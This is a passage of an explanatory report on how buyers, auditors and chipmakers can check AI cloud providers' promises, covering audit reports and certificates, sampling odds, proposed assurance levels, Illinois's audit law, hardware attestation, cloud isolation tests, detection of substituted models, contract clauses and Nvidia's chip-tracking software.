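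A report on a procedure's design can be correct even if staff stop following the procedure the next day. A report on operation is much better evidence that the provider kept its promise, but only for the months it covers. A certificate can be hard to classify as either, because the certification body checks whether the management system works in practice, but the buyer normally receives only a page or two naming the standard and the scope, without the tests or their results.

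### SOC 2 reports

SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) is the audit report that business customers in the United States most often request from a cloud provider. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants sets the rules for these audits. A Type 1 report covers the design of the provider's controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, usually three months to a year. Providers normally share either type only with customers and prospective customers who agree to keep it confidential.

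SOC 2 criteria fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the provider decides which of the others to include. The criteria are relevant to promises about protecting customers' data, and to the 2023 White House commitment on unreleased model weights if the weights are stored on systems within the report's scope. They are not relevant to promises about electricity bills or water.

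One SOC 2 security criterion comes close to requiring customer checks. The provider must register and authorise new users, including outside ones, before issuing them credentials. A shell company with a valid email address and a working payment card could pass registration, because the criterion doesn't require the provider to find out who owns the customer or how the customer intends to use the chips. However, the accountants' rules allow a SOC 2 examination to include extra criteria, so a buyer with enough bargaining power could ask the provider to have its customer checks audited in the same report.

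The scope of an audit report needs as much attention as the auditor's opinion. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, a legal commentary, advises organisations to ask whether a report covers the systems they depend on or "carves" them out, how old the tests are and what has changed since. A carve-out leaves a supplier's controls out of the audit. For example, a neocloud that leases its building may carve out the building's owner, who controls the doors and the backup power. The neocloud could then receive a clean report even if unauthorised people could reach the servers.

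### ISO/IEC 42001 certificates

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. It requires a company to set an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and the effects of its AI systems on people, and keep improving how it manages AI. Companies can get a certificate from an accredited body. It lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year in between.

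This standard most closely matches the promises about a provider's own conduct, such as the Accord's call for internal controls. It prescribes a process and lets the company decide how much risk is acceptable, so a certificate can't show that a model stays below the risk threshold its developer set under the Seoul commitments. The standard's control on customers covers whether the company considers their expectations and needs, but doesn't require the company to find out who they are.

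A certificate covers only the activities it names. When Amazon Web Services announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in November 2024, it listed four services: Amazon Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models; Amazon Q Business, an office assistant; Amazon Textract, which extracts text from documents; and Amazon Transcribe, which turns speech into text. The list did not include EC2, which rents out servers with AI chips, so buyers renting those servers could not rely on the certificate. Companies can extend a certificate later, so buyers should check its current scope.

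### The AI Controls Matrix

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix* is a catalogue of security and governance controls for AI, with separate responsibilities for cloud providers, model developers and other roles. According to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance into Assessment Framework* (2026), version 1.1 includes a questionnaire of 320 questions and tables that map its controls to other frameworks, including the EU AI Act. Providers complete the questionnaire themselves, so their answers are unverified until an auditor tests them.

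Version 1.1 also adds 13 controls on model security, covering model integrity, weight protection and inference security. An audit against these controls would be more specific evidence about the weight-protection promise than an ordinary SOC 2 report. The matrix requires an independent assessment at least once a year.

The auditing guidelines for providers help only indirectly with checks on customers. Their stated subjects are infrastructure security, the isolation of customers from one another, logging, identity controls and the supply chain. Under the guidelines, auditors check that the provider can see its automatic responses to events such as unusual resource use by a customer, and inspect how it detects abuse of its programming interfaces. Either control might alert the provider to a customer who is breaking the rules. An instruction on vetting covers the software and models that a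 provider publishes for customers, not the customers themselves. The matrix also makes each AI customer responsible for the risks within its own organisation. A buyer who wants know-your-customer checks audited should therefore ask the auditor which control covers them, and add one to the contract if there is none.

### Sampling 400 customer files

Even when customer checks are in scope, the auditor rarely reads every file. Suppose four of the invented provider's 400 customer files are bad, in the sense that nobody verified the customer's identity, and that the auditor recognises a bad file on reading it. The auditor picks 25 files at random. The chance of missing all four is

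(375 × 374 × 373 × 372) ÷ (400 × 399 × 398 × 397) = 0.77

The first fraction, 375 ÷ 400, is the chance that the sample misses the first bad file. If it does, the chance that it also misses the next one is 374 ÷ 399, and so on. The audit therefore finds at least one bad file only 23% of the time.

| Files sampled | Chance of finding at least one of the four |
|---|---|
| 25 | 23% |
| 50 | 42% |
| 100 | 69% |
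| 211 | 95% |
| 400 | 100% |

Auditors often choose samples of about 25 because they want to know whether a control generally works, and samples of that size are good at revealing widespread failure. If 40 of the 400 files were bad, a sample of 25 would include at least one of them 93% of the time. But a promise about dangerous customers is mostly about rare failures, which small samples often miss. If only 4 of the files were bad, the sample would include at least one of them 23% of the time. If the auditor had a 75% chance of recognising each bad file, the chance of finding any would fall to about 18%.

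Auditors can improve their odds of finding a bad file by choosing files according to risk. If the auditor can identify 60 riskier customers, such as newly founded companies with hidden owners, and all four bad files are among them, a random sample of 25 of those 60 files will include at least one bad file 89% of the time. But the result no longer describes the other 340 customers, and the auditor has to guess correctly which traits indicate risk.

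Auditors can't check customer files that they don't know about. A provider could hand over a list of 396 customers and leave out four whose files would reveal problems. The auditor could then read every file for the listed customers and find nothing wrong. Auditors therefore try to check the list against records kept for other purposes, such as invoices or bank receipts. A payment with no matching customer file would suggest that the list is incomplete. This comparison is weaker if the same people can alter both sets of records. It also misses a reseller's clients, who pay the reseller and may not appear in the provider's books. Auditors could also compare the list with a ledger of all chip use, if the provider keeps one.

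Even reading all 400 files would not expose rule-breakers who passed an honest identity check, because their files are in order.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Allegations against Delve, a compliance startup whose software helps companies obtain certificates and audit reports, raised doubts about whether buyers can trust such reports. In March 2026, an anonymous writer on Substack accused Delve of supplying clients with fake security certificates. According to Mondaq, the allegations are that Delve generated fraudulent audit reports and fabricated evidence of controls for hundreds of customers. Hindustan Times' *Indian-origin founder breaks silence on allegations against startup Delve* reports that the startup investor Y Combinator then parted ways with the company.

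Delve denied supplying fake audits. Its chief executive, Karun Kaushik, blamed a malicious actor who, he said, had bought the service under false pretences, stolen company data and started a smear campaign. He conceded that Delve "grew too fast and fell short of our own standard", and offered all customers free repeat audits from a new network of auditors. Neither account mentions a ruling by a court or regulator, so the fraud allegation is unproven, but the offer gave buyers who had relied on the old reports a good reason to ask for new ones. Mondaq suspects that such practices are not the norm, but sees no way to tell how widespread they are. It also advises suspicion when dozens of organisations all report zero incidents.

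An honest auditor can also go easy on a client. When the audited company picks the auditor, a firm that reports many problems risks losing the next contract. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes several rules to reduce this pressure in audits of AI companies. Lead auditors should hold no shares in the company they audit. The fee must not depend on the result, and no single client should provide a large share of an audit firm's income. Other fields often set that limit at 10% or 15%. Firms should separate audits from consulting, and people who move between an auditor and an audited company should wait before working on that company's audits.

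Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed fee isn't enough, because the auditor may still hope for future work. They therefore list other possible payers, including insurers, business users of AI, a fund run by a regulator and a levy on the industry. Insurers look promising because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. Evidence that such arrangements work is limited, and much of it comes from outside AI, including an experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India. Brundage and colleagues recommend no particular payment model, but they wanted to see progress by the end of 2026 in moving away from payment by the audited company.

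A large buyer of computing power could pay for an audit itself, under a contract that lets it choose the auditor. This removes the provider's influence over the fee but creates another conflict, because the provider's other customers may compete with the buyer and would have reason to object if the buyer's auditor read their files. A jointly funded auditor that reports only its conclusions would worry them less.

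### Levels of assurance

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote outside audits of the leading AI companies. According to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026), AVERI argues that these companies shouldn't assess their own work. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes AVERI as a research institute that plans some pilot audits but does not aim to become the industry's auditor.

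The January 2026 paper led by AVERI proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Each level indicates how thorough an audit was and which kinds of error or deception it could have missed.

| Level | Duration | Can find | Is likely to miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | weeks to a few months | glaring gaps between policies and documents | gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
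| AAL-2, moderate | months | negligence; policies that staff don't follow in the areas examined | problems in areas not sampled; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | several years | most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | collusion between several parties; tampered monitoring equipment | several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | continuous | deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden jobs | evasion methods that nobody has thought of | several million dollars a year |

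Brundage and colleagues say their cost estimates are very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January they considered the upper two levels infeasible, but thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit. At AAL-4, auditors would make unannounced inspections, and whistleblowers could earn rewards for revealing computing power the company had left out of its accounts.

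The levels describe audits of AI developers, but they can also classify audits of cloud providers. At AAL-1, an auditor would accept the invented provider's customer list. At AAL-2, the auditor would sample the files, with the odds calculated above. At AAL-3, the auditor would account for the site's chip use and compare it with the list, and so could find the four customers the provider left out. The auditor might still miss them, because in the paper's example of an AAL-3 conclusion, the auditor rules out only undisclosed training runs above an agreed threshold. The runs of a customer using half a megawatt could easily fall below it.

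Auditors' access is also harder to arrange at a cloud provider. A developer can show an auditor its own models and training records, but a provider holds other organisations' work, which it may have promised to keep confidential or may be technically unable to read. An AAL-3 audit of a provider would therefore probably need either consent from customers whom the buyer can't identify or methods that don't require reading their data.

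A yearly report also goes out of date faster in AI than in most businesses. The paper proposes that each finding should state the conditions it depends on and lapse automatically when one of them changes. For a provider, opening a new site or signing a large reseller would be a sensible trigger. An ordinary SOC 2 report has no such trigger, so the buyer has to ask what has changed since the end of the period it covers.

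### Audits under the Accord and state law

The external auditor under the White House Accord would assess a signatory's controls on its own frontier models, so an audit of Google would not cover the organisations renting Google's chips.

Illinois has gone further by making audits compulsory. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026. At that time it was the only AI law in the United States that required third-party audits, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains that California's and New York's frontier AI laws only require large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks.

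From 1 January 2028, large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year. These are companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The auditor checks whether the company publishes and follows a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including its measures to protect unreleased model weights. The auditor's report must also assess the company's internal controls and explain any material deviation from the law's requirements, and the lead auditor must sign it.

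The Act bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other and bans fees that depend on the result. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, so the auditor has an incentive to please it in order to win future work. The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. But the developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking.

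Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. DLA Piper found no provision explicitly giving a state body the right to the unredacted version. A buyer will therefore depend on the developer's judgement about what to redact, although the developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as confidentiality allows. An outside reviewer could check the redactions. Brundage and colleagues mention a case in which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read a company's unredacted safety document and could then comment publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable.

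The Act's audit requirement applies to a cloud provider only if the provider is itself a large frontier developer. Google would therefore face an audit for models above the threshold, and so would Amazon or Microsoft if they have trained such a model. A neocloud that only rents out chips would not face one. An auditor might still examine a neocloud's security if a developer stores its weights there, but only to judge how well the developer protects them.

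Some of a provider's customers will face audits because they are large frontier developers themselves. The auditor would go to each of them directly, without involving the provider. The invented provider's four rule-breakers are far too small to face such audits. By the rule of thumb used for the site's 115,000 chips, half a megawatt powers about 290 chips. Even if each chip sustained a generous 10¹⁵ operations per second, a rule-breaker with that many chips would need about 11 years to reach the Act's threshold when training a model from scratch.

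## What buyers and chipmakers can test for themselves

A buyer controls the machines it rents, so it can test that part of the provider's business directly. It can measure how fast the machines run, list the software on them and look for signs of other customers. Chipmakers can check more widely, since their chips are in many companies' data centers and providers depend on chipmakers for new supply.

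### What a buyer can measure

Speed is the easiest thing to test. The buyer runs a standard job on its cluster (a group of linked servers) and compares the result with a known figure for the same chips. Nvidia, which rents computing power as well as selling chips, publishes the standards it sets for its own suppliers (NVIDIA, 2026). Each block of chips a supplier hands over, such as a cluster of 512, must perform within 5% of Nvidia's target. A slow result could come from older chips, a faulty part or a badly configured network, and the buyer needs further tests to tell which.

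A buyer can check its bill against its own log of chip use. Nvidia allows its suppliers a metering error of 0.1% a month on machines reserved for one customer and 0.5% on shared ones. For 512 reserved chips over a 30-day month, the permitted error is about 369 out of 368,640 chip-hours. Other requirements are harder to test because they take months to measure or matter only during a failure. For these, suppliers grade themselves and Nvidia reviews the grades, so even a very large buyer relies partly on what its suppliers report.

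A buyer can check for known security flaws by comparing the software versions on its machines with the minimum versions listed in public security bulletins. This takes minutes, but it doesn't cover the software that the provider runs underneath, which the buyer can't see. If the buyer rents a virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others, the provider may also control what that machine reports about its hardware. A buyer who doubts the reported chip type needs evidence from the chip itself.

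### Attestation step by step

Attestation is a cryptographically signed statement by hardware about its identity and the software it runs. It works roughly like this:

1. During manufacture, the chipmaker puts a secret key into the chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the machine starts, the hardware computes a short fingerprint of the software it loads, called a measurement. Changing even one character of the software changes the measurement.
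3. The buyer sends the machine a fresh random number. The chip signs the measurement and the number together with its secret key, so the provider can't reuse an old answer.
4. The buyer checks the signature against the chipmaker's certificate.
5. The buyer compares the measurement with a reference value, which is the fingerprint of the software that it expects.

If every step succeeds, the buyer has good evidence that a genuine chip of a certain type loaded exactly the expected software. The last step is often the hardest, because someone trustworthy has to publish the reference value. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) points out that this requires open-source software and a way to verify the fingerprint of the AI model. A matching measurement doesn't mean that the software is safe, since the expected version may contain a flaw.

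The buyer must also make sure that the attested machine is the one running its job, because a provider could answer the challenge with one machine and run the job on another. To prevent this, the measured software can create an encryption key pair and include the public key in the signed statement. If the buyer encrypts its data with that key, only the attested software can read the data.

Attestation moves the buyer's trust from the provider to the chipmaker, as Cai and colleagues note. Buyers must still trust the provider to some extent, because it has physical access to the chips and could try to extract their keys. The protection also limits what the provider can see of the customer's data, and it reduces performance only modestly. Cai and colleagues ran a small language model on one Nvidia H100 with and without it. With 64 requests at a time, the protection reduced the number of tokens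 (words or pieces of words) produced per second by less than 3%, although users waited 16% longer for the first one. The larger obstacle is that buyers can use attestation only if providers offer it.

The result covers only the machines that the buyer challenges. A buyer who rents 512 of the invented provider's 115,000 chips could test less than half a percent of the site's chips and would learn nothing about who uses the rest.

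### SemiAnalysis's tests of 25 providers

Buyers who share a data center with other customers also need isolation, meaning that no customer can read or disturb another's work. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centers, tested this between April and July 2026 while preparing its next ranking of AI clouds. It tested 32 clusters from 25 providers extensively and checked other providers more lightly. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) describes the security results.

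The full procedure starts with an audit that takes minutes, followed by hours of performance tests and days of reliability tests with simulated hardware failures. The testers also interviewed providers and their customers. Their security testing began with simple checks of software versions and expanded to full audits during the project. They looked only for weaknesses that were already public, some more than three years old.

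They found serious failures of isolation:

- On one cluster, they could see 532 machine names and network endpoints, and some of the names revealed other customers.
- One provider's monitoring system used a key that opened the records of every customer, including banks, telecoms companies and a national intelligence agency. The records showed how busy the chips were, the names of projects and even the clients of resellers.
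- At several providers, the testers broke out of a container, a lightweight compartment for running software, and gained full control of the virtual machine around it. They did not try to break out of the virtual machine.
- At one provider, a series of flaws allowed one customer to run commands on another customer's machines. The testers demonstrated this between two accounts of their own, the second of which the provider had set up for the purpose.

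Large providers also failed some checks. Microsoft's Azure passed several version checks, but its Nvidia driver was older than the recommended minimum in one tested environment. An unnamed provider with a lower rating failed all four checks that Nanos and colleagues compare.

Buyers can't calculate a failure rate from the results because, despite the word "most" in the title, the evidence consists mainly of examples, without a count of how many of the 25 providers had each flaw. Providers supplied the clusters and knew who would be testing them, so they could have chosen their best machines. Some clusters may also have been worse than usual, since one provider blamed a missing protection on its rush to hand the cluster over.

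SemiAnalysis doesn't name the providers with the most serious flaws. It reported its findings to every provider that had supplied a cluster and gave them 90 days to fix the flaws. In each case, the provider confirmed the fix in writing or the testers verified it before the deadline. Withholding the names gives attackers less help, but it also means buyers can't tell whether their provider was affected. When a provider was slow or hostile, SemiAnalysis told that provider's investors and its current and prospective customers. Other buyers can ask their provider for its results or run SemiAnalysis's free tool for checking versions.

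In April 2026, one provider's marketing team twice asked SemiAnalysis to remove or reword an earlier sentence about network endpoints that the testers had been able to see. SemiAnalysis kept the sentence and corrected only the month of the test.

Buyers should get the provider's permission before running their own isolation tests, which could otherwise violate an acceptable use policy such as Amazon's. They should stop as soon as another customer's information appears, as the SemiAnalysis testers did after seeing the 532 names. A provider passes these tests if the buyer can't see any other customers, so the better its isolation, the less the buyer can learn about how those customers use their chips.

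### Has the provider substituted a cheaper model?

Many buyers pay for answers from a named AI model instead of renting machines. Neoclouds increasingly sell this access from the same infrastructure they rent out. A provider can save money by answering with a smaller model or with a quantized version of the promised one, which stores the model's parameters at lower numerical precision. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) lists subtler ways to save, such as letting the model reason for less time or reusing an answer to a similar question.

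Cai and colleagues tested several ways to detect a substitute model from its text alone. Earlier research had trained classifiers that told different models apart about 98% of the time. When Cai and colleagues used the same kind of classifier to distinguish quantized models from the originals, it was right 49% to 52% of the time, no better than guessing. Asking a model to identify itself revealed at most its family and developer. Llama 3 70B and its quantized version scored almost the same on a test of general knowledge, at 78.2% and 77.8%.

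A statistical comparison of many answers did better when the provider replaced a large model for every request. When the provider substituted a quantized version for only 20% of requests, the comparison was no better than chance. A dishonest provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model.

The probabilities a model assigns to each token are stronger evidence, because they change when anyone alters the model's parameters. But to check them, the buyer needs a reference copy of the model, and the provider has to release the probabilities, which Amazon's Bedrock and Nebius did not do in March 2025.

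### A newer test that needs only text

By late 2026, text-only tests had improved. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a method for models whose parameters are public. The buyer feeds each answer it received into its own copy of the promised model and measures how surprising the text is to that copy. The surprise of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the copy gave it, and the surprise of an answer is the sum over its tokens. Each answer then gets a score:

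z = (surprise of the answer − expected surprise) ÷ standard deviation

Honest providers choose different settings, which can make all their answers somewhat more or less surprising. So the method first adjusts the copy's temperature, a setting that controls randomness, until the batch's scores centre on zero. It then counts the answers that still score above 3. Honest scores don't follow a bell curve exactly; if they did, only 0.27 of 200 answers would score above 3 on average. The method therefore sets its threshold by simulating honest providers with 16 to 19 different configurations.

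To measure false alarms, the researchers used 26 services they had classified as honest based on the providers' documentation and a short test of the settings. The false alarm rate was at most 6.9% for each service. To measure detection, they mixed real answers from substitutes with answers they had generated from the promised model. The table shows the detection probability for 200 requests with ordinary user settings when the promised model was Qwen3.8-27B.

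| Substitute | 5% of answers substituted | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, another family | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller sibling | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside provider | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's own platform | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The last two rows concern the same substitute, so whether the test detects a substitute can depend on how the company serves it. The method also counts some changes in precision as honest settings, so it isn't designed to catch all quantization. An audit of 200 requests costs less than 16 cents in usage fees and takes a few minutes on the buyer's own chip, so a buyer can easily repeat it. But repeating it makes a false alarm more likely. At the highest measured false-alarm rate, a buyer who tested an honest service every month would have a 58% chance of at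 least one false alarm within a year, if the tests were independent.

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) found that legitimate changes in sampling temperature look quite different from a change of model. Its test flagged a small temperature change 8% of the time. The test could also distinguish two services that offered the same Qwen model at different precisions, but different companies ran them, so it may have detected a difference other than precision.

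### Tests with the provider's cooperation

A provider that wants to prove its honesty can make checking much easier by using a random seed that the buyer also has. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works. In many systems, the model gives every possible next token a score, and the software adds random noise to the scores and picks the token with the highest total. The same seed produces the same noise, so a buyer with a copy of the model can predict almost every token. In the paper's experiments, over 98% of tokens matched exactly, and the method detected parameters stored at 4-bit precision almost perfectly within 300 tokens.

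Small numerical differences between chips still cause some mismatches when the provider is honest. When the provider and the verifier used different Nvidia chips, a slight change in sampling temperature became hard to detect for one model. A mismatch can also come from an accidental bug. Karvonen and colleagues mention one at Anthropic that made its models' answers worse for weeks before anyone detected it.

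Mathematical proofs could remove the need for a copy of the model, but they are far too slow. One system that Karvonen and colleagues describe takes 2,646 seconds per token for a small model, or about nine days for a 300-token answer.

Several proposals try to reduce this cost for models whose parameters are secret. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the provider publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the promised model and keeps records of its calculations. An auditor sends requests as an ordinary user and demands proof for them only afterwards, so the provider can't treat test requests differently. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), the buyer recomputes selected blocks of the provider's calculation inside protected hardware. *FlashProve-Next* aims to prove that only a small fraction of the calculation deviated from the published configuration. All three depend on records that the provider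 could refuse to keep. If the model belongs to another company, that company should also confirm that the fingerprint is correct.

Most evidence of actual model substitution comes from a less reputable market. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, often in countries where the developers don't offer it. They tested 24 model endpoints at three of these services, and 11 failed an identity check. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of a set of medical questions correctly through Google's official service, but only about 37% through the resellers.

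Zhang and colleagues stress that a failed check is evidence of substitution but does not prove it or show intent. Individuals whose identities were unclear ran 15 of the 17 services, so the results are weak evidence of how often a hyperscaler or a large neocloud would cheat. The results do show that some buyers kept using such services without noticing a problem, and the 17 services appeared in 187 research papers.

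### What a contract adds

A buyer can use tests to check its own machines and the answers it receives. For promises about the rest of the provider's business, it needs enforceable rights. Four kinds of contract clause are useful, and the examples below apply them to the invented provider's promise to verify customers.

| Clause | Example | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Audit right | An auditor chosen by the buyer may inspect customer files once a year | The provider may limit which sites and files the auditor sees |
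| Warranty | The provider states that it verifies every customer's identity before renting out chips | The buyer has to show that the statement was false |
| Duty to notify | The provider reports any breach of its checks within 72 hours, without naming the customer | The provider has to notice the breach and admit it |
| Termination right | The buyer may leave without penalty if the provider doesn't repair a breach within 60 days | Moving to another provider may take months |

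The clauses work best together. A warranty makes the provider's public promise contractual. The audit and the duty to notify give the buyer a way to learn that the provider has broken that promise, and the right to leave gives the provider a reason to keep it.

Precise wording matters as much in supplier requirements as in a public promise. In Nvidia's, "shall" and "must" mark obligations, while "should" marks a recommendation that a supplier may ignore. Under those definitions, the "should" in the White House Accord, which Nvidia signed, would not bind a supplier.

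### Anthropic's $110 billion commitment to Amazon

Anthropic's contract with Amazon shows how little leverage a buyer may have over a provider's promise that isn't in the contract. Mint reports the terms from papers Anthropic filed before its planned stock market listing. Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud services through April 2036 and pay any shortfall. It can't cancel unless Amazon materially breaches the contract.

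A material breach is, roughly, a failure serious enough to undermine the purpose of the contract. Suppose Amazon stopped publishing the annual water figures it promised in October 2026. Unless the contract includes that promise, stopping would not breach it, and Anthropic would still owe the $110 billion. If the contract does include it, Anthropic would have to argue that the missing figures were serious enough to justify leaving. The same applies to a promise about other customers, and Mint mentions no such promise among the terms.

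Anthropic has some informal influence. Amazon has invested $13 billion in the company and built its Rainier data centers for Anthropic's models, so it would not want to lose Anthropic as a customer. But Anthropic also depends on cloud companies for sales. In the first half of 2026, 48% of its revenue came through its relationships with Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The best time for a buyer to ask for a clause is before signing or when negotiating for more capacity, because the provider can still lose business. Smaller buyers often have to accept standard terms, which gives them a reason to negotiate together.

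### Antitrust limits on buyers acting together

Buyers who act together need to consider antitrust law, especially if they compete with one another. The law firm Holland & Knight examines a related situation, in which leading AI companies agree to slow the development of more capable models. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing and plain limits on output, as illegal whatever the motive. They judge others by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

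Holland & Knight does not discuss joint demands on cloud providers, but its reasoning suggests that if AI companies agreed among themselves not to rent from any provider that doesn't check its customers, a court might see a boycott organised by competitors. They would probably face less risk if they helped write a common audit standard and each decided independently whether to require it. A company that negotiates a clause on its own avoids the problem because it has made no agreement with a competitor.

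### Nvidia's reported approval of renters

Nvidia has more leverage than most buyers because it can also supply providers with chips and guarantee them income. In July 2026 it introduced its AI Compute Partnership, in which it promises to rent capacity in new data centers and guarantees their operators a minimum revenue. Its commitments came to $36 billion.

In August, The Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia had told some participating providers to rent its chips only to customers it approved. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash*, the newspaper also reported that Nvidia had put some deals on hold. Some partners resented Nvidia's attempts to influence how they ran their businesses, and people inside Nvidia worried that it might draw antitrust scrutiny. On 28 August, Nvidia denied pausing the programme, saying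 that it was "still in place and continues to evolve due to high demand". In that statement, Nvidia didn't say whether it had asked to approve customers.

If the report is right, an outside company was able to demand a say over who else rents from the provider, which an ordinary buyer can't get. That wouldn't necessarily make AI safer, because a supplier might reject a customer for also buying chips from a competitor rather than for being dangerous. That possibility helps explain the antitrust worry. A buyer could rely on such approvals only if it knew the criteria and someone independent checked how Nvidia applied them.

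### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia also has a technical way to check on providers. In May, it made Fleet Intelligence, its software for monitoring and optimising large groups of chips, generally available (NVIDIA, 2026). The chips' operator installs a small open-source program on its servers, which sends data to a cloud service run by Nvidia. The program can read data but can't shut chips down or change how they work (Jacobs, *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*). On Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, the program also uses attestation to confirm that the hardware is genuine and its configuration intact.

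Software can estimate a chip's location partly from network delays. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a server sends a message and receives the chip's reply within one millisecond, the chip can be at most about 100 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel there and back. The operator can make a chip appear farther away by adding delay, but it can't make the signal travel faster. A short delay is therefore good evidence that the chip is nearby, if the reply really comes from that chip.

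At first, operators could decline to use the tool, which made it a weak defence against smuggling, as Jacobs observed. Nvidia then began to require it from providers in Southeast Asia that wanted to become official partners, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Partners get preferred access to scarce chips, so providers have a strong reason to agree. The tool was still voluntary for other operators, and Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every user.

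On 30 November 2026 Nvidia extended the requirement to all neoclouds outside the United States. According to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*, the aim is to confirm chips' identity and location during inspections by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the American agency that enforces export controls. Nvidia also plans to inspect customers' sites after delivery. It has not announced penalties for providers that refuse. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), Nvidia also gave no timetable and did not explain how inspectors will verify locations.

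Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 chips, which is fewer than the estimate for the invented provider's single site. TecnoAndroid notes that this number measures how widely operators have installed the tool, but not how well it catches diverted chips.

The tool's location checks also can't replace checks on customers. A company can rent chips abroad over the internet without moving any hardware, so a chip may be where it should be while a forbidden customer uses it. The four rule-breakers at the invented provider rent about 1,160 chips. All of those chips could be genuine, correctly configured and in the right building, and they would then pass every identity and location check.

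## What a cloud provider can learn about its customers

Checks on chips don't cover the organisation that rents them. The provider is the natural source of information about that organisation, since it signs up the customer, runs the machines and sends the bill. But most providers have built their services so that they don't see the content of their customers' work, so they can't vouch for it.

### What providers record by default

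*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines what providers know about their customers, using interviews and the privacy policies of six companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and CoreWeave. The table summarises the findings, starting with the records least directly related to customers' computing work.

| Record | Examples | Do providers collect it? | Can a customer falsify it? |
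|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and payment | name, billing address, card details, internet addresses | yes | much of it |
| Rented hardware | type of machine, number of hours | yes | hardly or not at all |
| Activity of the cluster | power draw, network traffic between machines | yes | partly, by running the job differently, probably at a cost in speed |
| Activity of each machine | how busy the chips' cores and memory are | some do | partly, in the same way |
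| The work itself | code, data, training settings | normally not | does not apply |

Providers keep these records to bill customers, maintain the machines, catch fraud and market new services. The identity records are the least reliable, because customers supply most of the information in them. Customers can hardly falsify their hours of use, because the provider's own systems count them.

Chip-hours (the number of chips multiplied by the hours rented) also put a ceiling on what a customer could have computed:

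Maximum operations = number of chips × seconds rented × peak operations per second

One of the invented rule-breakers has about 290 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second. Together they can perform at most 7.5 × 10²³ operations in a 30-day month, far below the Illinois threshold of 10²⁶. The provider can't tell from the bill whether the customer trained a small model, answered users' questions or left the chips idle.

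The table's last row includes model weights, code and data. Without access to these, a provider can't verify what kind of data a developer used for training or whether it ran a particular safety test, according to Heim and colleagues. The same limit applies when a provider investigates a complaint. When Microsoft reviewed an Israeli military customer, for instance, it had to rely on its own business records.

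### Four roles for providers

Heim and colleagues want governments to use providers as intermediaries in enforcing AI law, much as they already use banks against money laundering and airlines for checks on passengers. They propose four roles:

- **Securer.** The provider protects customers' models and data from theft. Ordinary protection at a careful provider is probably good enough against opportunists, but not against hackers working for a state.
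- **Record keeper.** The provider stores information about who rented how much computing power, so that investigators can later trace an incident to a real organisation.
- **Verifier.** The provider actively checks who its customers are and whether their use of the chips matches what they have declared.
- **Enforcer.** The provider limits or ends access for customers who break the rules.

Most of this is technically feasible. Providers already keep extensive records and can close an account whenever they choose. But they can't see which model a customer is using, so they can't block one model while leaving the rest of the account running.

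Record keeping takes much less effort than verification. A provider can store every customer's chip-hours for years without anyone looking at them, so a provider that keeps its promise to "maintain records" may still miss a breach. A verifier has to compare the records with other information, such as the customer's account of its work. Suppose the law requires developers to notify the government before very large training runs, and a customer tells its provider that it is training several small models. The provider could check whether the customer's machines are working as several separate groups or as one large one, and ask for an explanation if they are working as one.

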